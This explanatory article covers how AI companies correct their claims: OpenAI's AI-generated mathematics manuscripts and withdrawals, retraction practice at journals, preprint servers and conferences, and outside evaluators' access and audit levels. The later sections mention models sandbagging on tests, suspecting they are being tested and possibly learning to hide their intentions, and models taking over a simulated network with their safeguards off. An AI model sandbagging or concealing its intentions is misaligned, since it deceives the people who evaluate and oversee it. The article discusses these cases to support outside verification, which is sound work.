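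OpenAI removed the sentence about a decade without progress from its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as a copy from August 4 shows. The page now says only that each result resolves or substantially advances a long-standing open problem, and it has no note of the change. The Scientific American article, by contrast, ends with a dated editor's note about the spelling of Miller's first name.

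Because OpenAI edited the page without noting the change, the rest of the page is less reliable as evidence of what the company originally claimed. Willison understood OpenAI to be claiming a computing cost of less than $2,000 for each problem. The August 4 copy gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for all ten together, as Scientific American and noze also reported. Willison may have misread the page, or OpenAI may have changed this sentence too. A later reader would need a copy saved on August 1 to be sure.

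OpenAI edited the announcement but defended the paper. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. The company planned "small updates" to the paper that week and described them as standard academic practice.

This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. Mathematicians often miss a relevant paper and add the citation in a later version, and colleagues don't usually call that misconduct. The pattern Miller described could also be unintentional, because a language model can reproduce an argument without a record of where it came from. But OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and could have searched the literature for the most important arguments. Miller's criticism was not about correctness, so taking responsibility for correctness did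 not answer it. OpenAI also in effect conceded Fournier-Facio's point about the publicity when it rewrote the sentence about a decade without progress.

A more serious accusation followed in September, when OpenAI announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied the allegation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Such an allegation is much harder for outsiders to judge than a missing citation, which they can find by comparing two papers, because many of the relevant records would be inside the company.

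OpenAI first announced its Navier–Stokes result on a press call, before outsiders could read the proof. The paper and Lean version it later published narrowed the original claim, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported, and the company said it would not claim the prize. Publishing the details can therefore correct a claim without anyone calling it a correction. Readers who remember only the press call will still have the broader claim in mind.

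### What the advisory group asked for

Later in September, OpenAI said that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which ones or when it would publish the proofs. Mathematicians complained that they could not check such a claim. By then, more than 8,000 people had signed a statement criticising the haste of the Navier–Stokes announcement, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

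OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The mathematicians founded the group, though OpenAI's approach led to it and some news reports describe it as OpenAI's creation.

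AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use, then advises companies that continue. It starts from a long-standing norm that people who write a paper should understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI model can now produce a proof that the person who prompted it can't understand, check or take full responsibility for.

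The recommendations include these:

- Publish significant results promptly, and don't turn them into marketing exercises.
- Disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind a result.
- Provide machine-checkable versions of the proofs as far as possible.
- Put the papers in independent repositories.
- Pay for mathematicians to study the results, through grants or conferences that outside non-profit organisations manage.
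- Give mathematicians fair access to the technology.

The group drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and wrote that a "clear plurality" supported the recommendations. That is weaker than a majority, and respondents probably care more about the subject than most. Whatever their level of support, several of the recommendations would make errors easier to find and correct. Machine checking catches mistakes before publication, disclosing the prompts lets outsiders see how much help the model had, and a repository outside the company's control preserves its original claims.

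However, a company that waits until it has a machine-checked version of every proof will publish some results late, though it will have less to correct than one that publishes at once. OpenAI faced this choice a week later.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in a public GitHub repository. It sorted them into 372 families of related results, each of which can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

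The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers relied on. One of the three concerned a question in eight-dimensional geometry related to the Hodge conjecture, which is another of the Millennium Problems.

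A sign error is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. It can break a proof because many proofs depend on two quantities cancelling out. If a proof needs *a* − *a* = 0 and the correct expression is *a* + *a*, the author is left with 2*a*, and every later step that used the zero fails. An error in one paper can also undermine others. If paper A builds an object with a certain property, and papers B and C assume that the object exists, a mistake in A removes the support for all three. The theorems in B and C might still be true, but nobody has proved them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread and that he expected people to find more.

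OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It described the changes as proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an update to one obsolete citation. These vary a lot in importance. A repaired proof leaves the theorem standing, while a corrected statement means the original theorem was wrong as written. A clearer hypothesis may only change the wording, or it may mean that the result covers fewer cases than readers had thought. According to Infobae, *The Conversation* reported that some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions, which is more serious than OpenAI's list suggests. The total of 14 is therefore a poor measure of how much went wrong, and a reader who relies on one of these papers would need to compare its versions.

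#### Who found the error

Published accounts disagree on who discovered the problems. OpenAI says it discovered them through an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which drew partly on Retraction Watch. Infobae, summarising an article in Scientific American, attributes the discovery to "experts", which many readers will take to mean outsiders.

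OpenAI's account seems more likely. Within a day, the company had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14 others, which looks more like a review of the whole collection than a response to one complaint. Both accounts may also be true, since the experts could have been working for OpenAI, or an outsider's message could have prompted the audit. But the evidence that OpenAI found the error itself is mainly the company's own word. Who found the error matters for judging the company's checks, which worked but came a day too late if the audit found it, and missed it if outsiders did.

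#### How many proofs a computer had checked

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository's figure, which Infobae and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* both report. If each of the 372 families has one main result, that is about 156 results. Fakti.bg reports that an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch the company had released about 50% of the results without full verification. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the representative may have been counting all results and not only the main ones, or may have counted some forms of human checking as full verification. The repository's figure is the better one to quote because it is clear what it measures.

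The Lean-checked proofs are correct, so the risk of further withdrawals is limited to the others. Lean would have rejected a proof broken by a sign error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI warned in the repository that some of these results could have problems.

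#### What the corrections left behind

OpenAI set rules for the repository in advance. It records each correction as a new version, keeps earlier versions public, and withdraws any manuscript it can't repair. Each of the three withdrawn papers has a notice explaining the gap in its argument, and the repository includes a history of corrections and removals. This is much better than what OpenAI did in August. Readers can use these records to see why one news report counts 722 manuscripts and another 719.

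OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, also mentions a protocol for citations. A mathematician who used a theorem on October 6 may have relied on a version that OpenAI replaced on October 7. A citation that identifies the version lets later readers check which one the mathematician used, but it does not alert the mathematician to the change. OpenAI can trace a mistake through its own manuscripts, but it has no comparable list of other people's work that builds on them. Mistakes in system cards spread in the same way. A wrong score can end up in launch posts, rankings and purchasing decisions, and the developer has no list of those either.

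OpenAI hosts the repository, so the old versions stay public only as long as the company keeps them up. The advisory group had asked for independent repositories for AI-generated results, and OpenAI said it was still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. OpenAI followed the group's advice more closely on disclosure, publishing summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, estimates of computing power and statistics on the number of problems attempted. But it did not release the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland also wanted a list of the problems the model had failed to solve. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group stressed its involvement was not an endorsement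 of the results.

#### Who does the checking

Three withdrawals and 14 revisions affected 2.4% of the manuscripts. This share includes only problems found within about a day, so it is a poor estimate of the true error rate. Finding the remaining errors will take much longer. A specialist who spent a week on each of the roughly 216 main results without a Lean proof would need more than four years. Producing the average result took OpenAI the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

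Some of the specialists were reluctant to start. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said some of the texts were so poorly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive. He noticed that the papers he read cited other people's work better. Poor citation had been the main complaint in August.

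OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. That is a fair warning to specialists, who should hold each document to a lower standard as a result. But the company also presented the release as new results that would advance the frontier of knowledge, and most people will remember that description.

Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. This would have kept the three faulty papers out of the initial release but delayed more than half of the main results, most of which are probably sound. To avoid that delay, OpenAI could have published everything at once and based its headline numbers only on the checked results. It would still have had to withdraw the three manuscripts on October 7, but its headline claim would not have changed.

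## How academic retraction works, and how company corrections differ

OpenAI itself decided to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts and wrote the notices. If a journal had published those papers, its editor would have made the decision under written guidelines. The best-known ones come from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an association of journals and publishers. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), an editor should retract an article if its content or data are so flawed that readers can't rely on the findings, whether the cause is an honest mistake or misconduct. The purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors.

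### From complaint to decision

A case often starts with an email from a reader. The editor judges whether the complaint is specific enough to pursue, then sends it to the authors and asks for an explanation or the original data. A good answer can end the matter. If the editor is still unsure, for example about whether an experiment took place, the editor usually contacts the authors' university, which can examine laboratory records and interview staff. COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity* (2024) makes journals accountable for the published record and universities for a responsible research environment. A university can therefore discipline a researcher, but the journal decides whether to retract the paper.

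According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, the editor can then issue a correction if the error is small, leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct. A retraction requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct such as plagiarism or a rigged peer review. If the concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible problems. If the dispute is a matter of scientific judgement, the editor can instead publish an exchange of letters.

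An expression of concern is usually temporary. The editor may later correct the article, retract it, or decide that it needs no change. Sometimes nobody can settle the question, for example because the data no longer exist, and the expression of concern becomes permanent.

COPE revised its guidelines in September 2025, partly because of complaints about slow retractions. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* (2025) lists circumstances that should no longer delay a retraction notice, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished university investigation. If a credible concern will take several months to resolve, the editor should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. The new guidelines also let editors name the person who raised the problem in the notice, with that person's permission, and add undisclosed use of AI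 to the grounds for retraction.

The guidelines still set no deadline. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose complaints have led to many retractions, thinks a journal should publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. That is a fair point about the investigation, but Grey was asking about the delay after the decision. The guidelines are also only advisory, and a case from the summer of 2026 shows that a journal can depart from them.

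### Authors can ask for a retraction, but the editor decides

In 2000, a journal now called JAMA Internal Medicine published a study of 133 patients with osteoarthritis. The authors concluded that controlled-release oxycodone was safe and effective and that withdrawal symptoms were rare. Purdue, which made the drug under the name OxyContin, had paid for the study. Documents from a 2007 criminal case showed that Purdue had withheld data on withdrawal symptoms. The company had known a year before publication that eight participants might have had them.

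Andrew Kolodny, who directs opioid policy research at Brandeis University, asked the journal for a retraction in October 2025 and again in December. The journal refused both times. In July 2026 he asked again with seven co-signatories, two of whom had co-written the original study. The signatories, including Alexander (2026), cited guidelines from COPE and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE).

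The journal refused again. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won’t retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no ‘falsification’* reports that the editors had seen no evidence of fabrication or falsification in the article and said they could not retract it unless all the surviving coauthors agreed. One of the two authors who had signed the letter then changed his mind, saying he had signed in haste and found the article accurate on rereading it.

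Both of the journal's reasons assume a stricter standard for retraction than the guidelines set. COPE asks whether readers can rely on the findings, and authors who never saw the missing data could have written an unreliable paper without falsifying anything. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* says that authors should preferably sign a retraction, but it allows the editor to be the sole author if they won't. The journal does have a substantive argument for not retracting the article, which disclosed Purdue's funding and reported two patients with withdrawal symptoms. But even if that argument is sufficient, there seems little reason not to add a note telling readers about the court documents. The New England Journal of Medicine added a note for readers to a short letter that other authors had heavily cited as evidence that opioid addiction was rare.

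A journal can also retract a paper at its authors' request but give reasons they dispute. In August 2026, BMJ Group retracted a paper on COVID-19 vaccines and excess deaths after its authors requested this because they worried that people were misinterpreting it. Retraction Watch's *BMJ Group retracts paper on COVID-19 vaccines and mortality* (2026) describes a notice of more than 700 words in which the journal gave its own criticisms, which the authors disputed. The summary of the institution's investigation, which found carelessness but no misconduct, was dated January 2025, about a year and a half before the retraction.

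### What a retraction leaves for later readers

In *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) sets out how publishers should announce a retraction. The publisher should add "RETRACTED:" to the start of the article's title. The colon keeps software from flagging papers on subjects such as retracted teeth as retracted. The publisher should also watermark the PDF and put the retraction date at the top of every page.

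The retraction notice is published separately, is free to read, and should explain the reason for the retraction. The notice and the article link to each other. The article stays public, so later readers can see both what the authors claimed and why the journal retracted it. Publishers remove the text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to somebody's privacy, and even then they keep the title and the authors' names.

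Labels and links help only people who go back to the article, so the publisher also sends the same information in machine-readable form to the databases that index the article. One of the main ones is Crossref, a registry that issues permanent identifiers for research papers and now also runs the Retraction Watch Database. That database had more than 60,000 retractions in August 2025 and more than 64,000 by May 2026. Zotero, a free reference manager, checks its users' libraries against it and warns them about any retracted papers they have saved. A mathematician who cited a faulty theorem could therefore learn of the problem without revisiting the page, which isn't possible with OpenAI's repository.

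NISO also recommends, but does not require, that publishers tell the people responsible for closely related work about a retraction "if feasible". Such work includes preprint versions and any meta-analysis that used the retracted data. The document does not cover ordinary corrections. If a journal corrects one number in a table, the old number can remain in other people's work, much as an outdated score from a system card does.

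### Preprint servers

A preprint has no journal editor, so the server that hosts it decides how to handle complaints. Servers call their equivalent of a retraction a withdrawal, and they can act quickly, sometimes with little procedure. On July 24, 2026, within days of a news story about a suspected research factory, Research Square withdrew three manuscripts by the student who ran it. A coauthor of two of them told Retraction Watch that she had received no warning, no evidence and no chance to reply. Research Square says it contacts authors directly to tell them about its decisions, whereas a journal following COPE's process would have asked for their side before deciding.

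In late 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and computer science, reporting that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company's laboratory discover 44% more new materials. The paper was widely covered in the press and praised by leading economists. In January 2025, a computer scientist raised doubts about it with two MIT professors who had supported the work, and the professors took the matter to the university.

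On May 16, 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin or validity of the paper's data, or in the research. This was a disavowal rather than a retraction, because MIT had not published the paper. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and asked the journal considering the paper to drop it. MIT said it understood that only authors could request a withdrawal from arXiv, and that it had told the student author to do so but he had not. The university did not release its findings, citing student privacy rules. The public therefore can't examine the evidence for MIT's conclusion, which is also a common complaint about AI companies' internal investigations.

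### Machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, and some computing societies have formal rules for withdrawing or retracting conference papers. ACM's policy, for example, covers withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal. But having rules doesn't guarantee that societies use them often. Retraction Watch noted that by August 2026, the engineering society IEEE had retracted 66 (about 3%) of 2,062 conference papers that an April study had linked to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

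The three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have even fewer procedures for dealing with flawed papers, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They have no permanent editorial board that can remove a paper and no way to attach a correction. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw accepted work, and authors rarely do so voluntarily. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but few people read the comments.

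One example from Schaeffer and colleagues is a paper on a method called Doc2Vec. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. To learn this, a reader has to piece together comments from around the internet.

In another example, a 2020 OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries gave a formula for how far a model's output shifts when somebody generates several answers and keeps the best one. Other researchers built on the formula for years, but it gives only an upper limit on the shift, which can be well above the true value. The error may have been harmless, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the correct value changed the earlier studies' conclusions, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so.

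One proposal is for conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could submit criticism of earlier papers for peer review. Researchers whose work was criticised would take part in the review. The track would cover papers with wrong results, as well as papers whose results hold up but whose conclusions go too far. It would give critics more credit and visibility than a blog post does. But it would not label the original paper, so a reader who found only the original would miss the criticism.

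NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position-paper track and has since tried something narrower. As an experiment, it made the existing Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its December 2026 meeting. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites attempts, successful or not, to reproduce claims published since 2025. The papers must pass review at a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and appear in its proceedings instead of those of NeurIPS. The conference starts in Sydney on December 6, so it is too early to judge the experiment. The track should suit somebody who reran a test and got a different number, but it is a poor fit for a critic who accepts the number and disputes the conclusion.

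### Two AI papers in journals

In May 2025, the Springer Nature journal Humanities & Social Sciences Communications published an analysis of 51 studies comparing students who used ChatGPT with students who did not. The paper reported a large positive effect on learning. Soon afterwards, Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher who runs the firm Meaning Processing, warned on LinkedIn that it seemed to combine studies whose students and teaching methods were too different for the results to be averaged.

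The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026, citing discrepancies in the analysis, after the authors did not respond to its inquiries. By then the paper had more than 500 citations and almost half a million readers, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction came eleven months after publication, which is fairly quick, but people had already shared the paper widely as top-quality evidence. Readers cannot tell from the word "discrepancies" whether the authors copied numbers wrongly, included unsuitable studies or did something worse.

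The dispute over Google's chip-design paper has lasted much longer. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large components of a computer chip better than human experts and in far less time. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Critics complained that the paper lacked the detail others needed to check it.

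Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the admiring commentary that Nature published alongside Google's paper. His group then tried to reconstruct the method and found that human experts usually beat it. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Nature alerted readers to concerns about the paper in September 2023, and that Kahng had retracted his commentary.

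Google's main reply was that Kahng's group had not tested the real method. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) called the scepticism unfounded and argued that the group had used far less computing power and skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is supposed to train on many chips before being used on a new one. Google also pointed to its own use of AlphaChip, which has helped design several generations of its AI chips, as well as other processors, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

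The objection about pre-training is strong, because a method that depends on experience will look worse if a tester gives it none. Google's commercial use is weaker evidence, because a company can use a tool to save time even if its layouts are no better than those from the best alternative. To settle whether AlphaChip's layouts are better, someone would have to run it and its rivals on the same public designs with comparable computing power. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, released designs for such a comparison, along with a stronger version of simulated annealing, an older technique that searches for a good layout through many small random changes.

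Nature's inquiry ended in April 2024. Google says the journal found entirely in its favour and removed the editor's note that September, according to Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. The paper remains in the journal, but many specialists still don't accept the result. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM that people could not call Google's claims wrong but had not been able to verify them either, and that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Nature and the sceptics can both be right, because an editor who finds too little evidence for a retraction has not confirmed the paper's claims. A journal also has much the same difficulty checking a company's research as any other outsider, since the company holds the data.

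### How well the system works

Retraction is slow. In *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences* (2022), Michele Avissar-Whiting, who worked at the company behind Research Square, studied 30 retracted journal articles that had first appeared as preprints. These took an average of 278 days from publication to retraction, compared with 678 days for all papers in the Retraction Watch Database published after 2014. Preprints may expose errors sooner, but many of the preprints were recent when she collected the data in November 2021, so some of the slower retractions had not happened yet. That would make the average look shorter than it really is.

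A team at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi compared withdrawn preprints with retracted journal articles on COVID-19. Science Chronicle's *COVID-19 saw more retractions in science journals than preprints* gives a median of 29 days to withdrawal for 40 preprints and 139 days to retraction for 143 journal articles. The papers all covered the same disease and dated from the same two years or so, which makes the comparison fairer. The pandemic also brought unusual scrutiny, and 139 days is far quicker than usual for a journal retraction.

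Even a prompt retraction notice often fails to reach readers. Only 11 of the 30 preprints in Avissar-Whiting's study carried a clear sign that the journal had retracted the later version. The journals rarely mentioned that a preprint existed, so preprint servers had to find out about the retractions themselves.

Other researchers also keep citing retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, reported that about 5% of these citations acknowledge the retraction. Some of the other 95% may be harmless, such as a passing reference in an introduction, but many authors probably didn't know about the retraction. NISO finished its standard for communicating retractions only in June 2024, so better labels may raise the figure.

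### Journals and AI companies compared

The journal column below describes what the guidelines recommend, though individual journals often fall short of them. The company column describes common practice, because AI companies have no shared guidelines for correcting their claims.

| | Journal | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The editor. Authors can request a retraction or object to one. | The company that made the claim. |
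| What triggers action | Credible evidence of an error or misconduct, from anyone. | The company's own view that it should change something, sometimes after public criticism. |
| What notice is left | A separate, dated notice that gives the reason and is free to read. | Anything from a detailed change log to nothing at all. |
| Whether the original survives | Yes, with a label. Removal is rare. | Sometimes. OpenAI's mathematics repository keeps old versions, but companies also delete posts and overwrite pages. |
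| How the notice spreads | Through Crossref, indexes and reference software, though many readers still miss it. | Through news reports and social media, or when a reader returns to the page. |
| What sanction follows | None automatically. The retraction stays on the authors' record, and an employer may discipline them. | Usually only embarrassment, although the law can penalise some false statements. |

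For example, suppose a reader finds a sign error in the central step of paper A's proof, and papers B and C rely on A's result.

If A is in a journal, the reader writes to the editor, who asks the authors to respond and may consult another specialist. If the authors can repair the step, the editor publishes a correction and the theorem stands. If the theorem holds only in special cases, the editor has to judge whether enough of the main result survives to justify a correction. If nobody can repair the proof, the editor should retract the paper, even though everyone acted honestly.

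B and C might be in other journals, with different authors and editors. A's publisher should tell those journals if it can, but each editor would have to open a separate case, and one might reach a different decision. The preprint of A may stay online without a label. The process could easily take a year, though it should take less if the authors admit the error.

OpenAI dealt with an error of this kind in a day. It had published all three affected manuscripts itself, so it had no editors to persuade. Companies can also correct test scores more easily than journals can. OpenAI could correct its HealthBench scores within weeks because it still had the model and the test. A journal editor with the same doubt would have to ask the authors for their data, which they might not have kept.

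These quick corrections all involved errors that the company accepted. A journal's average includes many cases in which authors fought the retraction or ignored the editor's emails, so the two speeds are not really comparable. If OpenAI had answered the reader's complaint about paper A by insisting that the proof was fine, the reader could have posted a rebuttal but would have had no editor to appeal to. A rebuttal might be enough in mathematics, since other specialists can check the step themselves. It would be much less effective against a claim that a model's risk is low, because the evidence is inside the company.

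Companies could help their corrections reach more readers fairly cheaply. Crossref registers reports as well as journal articles, so a developer could give each system card a permanent identifier and attach later corrections to it. Software that already warns researchers about retracted papers could then be adapted to flag changed safety claims. The developer would still decide whether to make a correction.

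## What an outside checker needs to see

How much an outsider needs to see depends on the claim. An outsider can use the public product to check how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests, but not to check whether a committee met before the launch.

### Six kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest. Each kind has a blind spot.

| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
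|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests. | The model could not help with a weapon even if its safeguards failed. |
| The model without safeguards | The model can't break into a certain test network on its own. | The released product's safeguards would stop an attacker. |
| Raw reasoning text | The model solved the test problems without writing about ways to cheat. | The model has no hidden goals. |
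| Checkpoints and weights | A little extra training does not bring out a dangerous skill. | The developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. |
| Training data and logs | The test questions were not in the training data. | Managers read the test results before they approved the release. |
| Staff and internal records | The safety committee approved the release before the launch. | The model will behave in use as it did in the tests. |

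The public product usually has filters that block some requests before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the user. If a tester asks for help with a weapon and gets none, the model may be unable to help, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the request or the answer.

Developers can remove this ambiguity by switching off the filters and giving evaluators a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended.

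AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not describe the models as the public uses them. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI similarly said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. That is a fair reply, but it is also a new safety claim, and checking it would take another round of tests with those safeguards on.

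A model's chain of thought, the raw text it writes while working out an answer, can expose sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly on a test. This text is more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. If a model writes that it is probably being tested, the evaluator knows it suspects a test, but a model can also suspect one without writing it down. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals. Apollo would itself benefit from such access, but that does not make its argument less valid.

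*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, which can include the chain of thought and the output of earlier checkpoints. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and change the internal calculations freely.

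Grey-box access lets an evaluator read the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the probability of that exact wording in a single pass, but would need a separate calculation for each other wording of the same advice.

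Even full control of a model's weights won't show an evaluator how the model was trained. That requires training data and logs, which can reveal whether test questions leaked into the training material and whether the developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Such penalties might teach the model to hide its intentions. Interviews and internal records can show what the developer's staff did. An auditor can compare a release checklist with the dates on the approvals, then ask staff in different departments how they really make release decisions.

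### Confirming a test or running a new one

An evaluator with good access still has to choose between checking the developer's work and starting afresh. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls the first approach confirmation and the second robustness.

Confirming a claim can mean rerunning the developer's test, reviewing its design, or reviewing the whole argument from the results to the conclusion. Each catches different mistakes. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help make a biological weapon by asking it 200 questions about dangerous microbes. Rerunning the test would expose a bug in the marking software but repeat any flaw in the design. Someone reviewing the design might notice that the questions test textbook biology and not the practical steps where an amateur would get stuck, but miss the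 bug. Someone reviewing the whole argument might accept the score but find that the developer had treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

In a robustness assessment, the evaluator picks the methods. It might watch volunteers try to plan laboratory work with the model's help, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. This is the better way to find risks the developer never considered. But, as with different scaffolds, a worse result does not show that the developer misreported its own test.

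An evaluator rerunning the developer's test needs the developer's set-up, but one running its own test can often work with a representative version of the model and few documents. It may, however, want a version with less safety training.

OpenAI asked outside evaluators to confirm its safety testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than repeat it. The main safety question was whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model into something dangerous. OpenAI tried to do so itself, which took more infrastructure than most outsiders have, and the evaluators were then asked to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it changed its fine-tuning process in response and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. This was a sensible use of the reviewers'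 time, but it left them with no independent attempt to compare with OpenAI's.

### Grading the audit

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mostly by sending it prompts, plus some documents and interviews about that system | Most of what the company says about itself |
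| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems with some view of their internals, samples of training and test logs, incident and decision records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any model, record, decision or member of staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
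| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that and the computing hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and that nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

AAL-1 was the highest level that existing audits had reached when the proposal appeared. An auditor at that level can spot dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, as well as obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and it would miss deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. That should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but the auditor could still miss a secret training run.

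Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. They estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, but they called these figures very uncertain. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford any of these amounts.

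The obstacles to the top two levels are mostly technical and organisational. An auditor at AAL-3 must be able to say that no large training run went unreported, so it needs a trustworthy account of how the company used all its computing power. It also needs software that detects when a model has changed and cancels any finding that no longer applies. The proposal also requires organisations that do not yet exist, including several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, as well as money from someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds chips that can produce proof of what they ran and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and would probably need governments to take part. In January, Brundage and colleagues suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 at the earliest, provided that large investments began soon.

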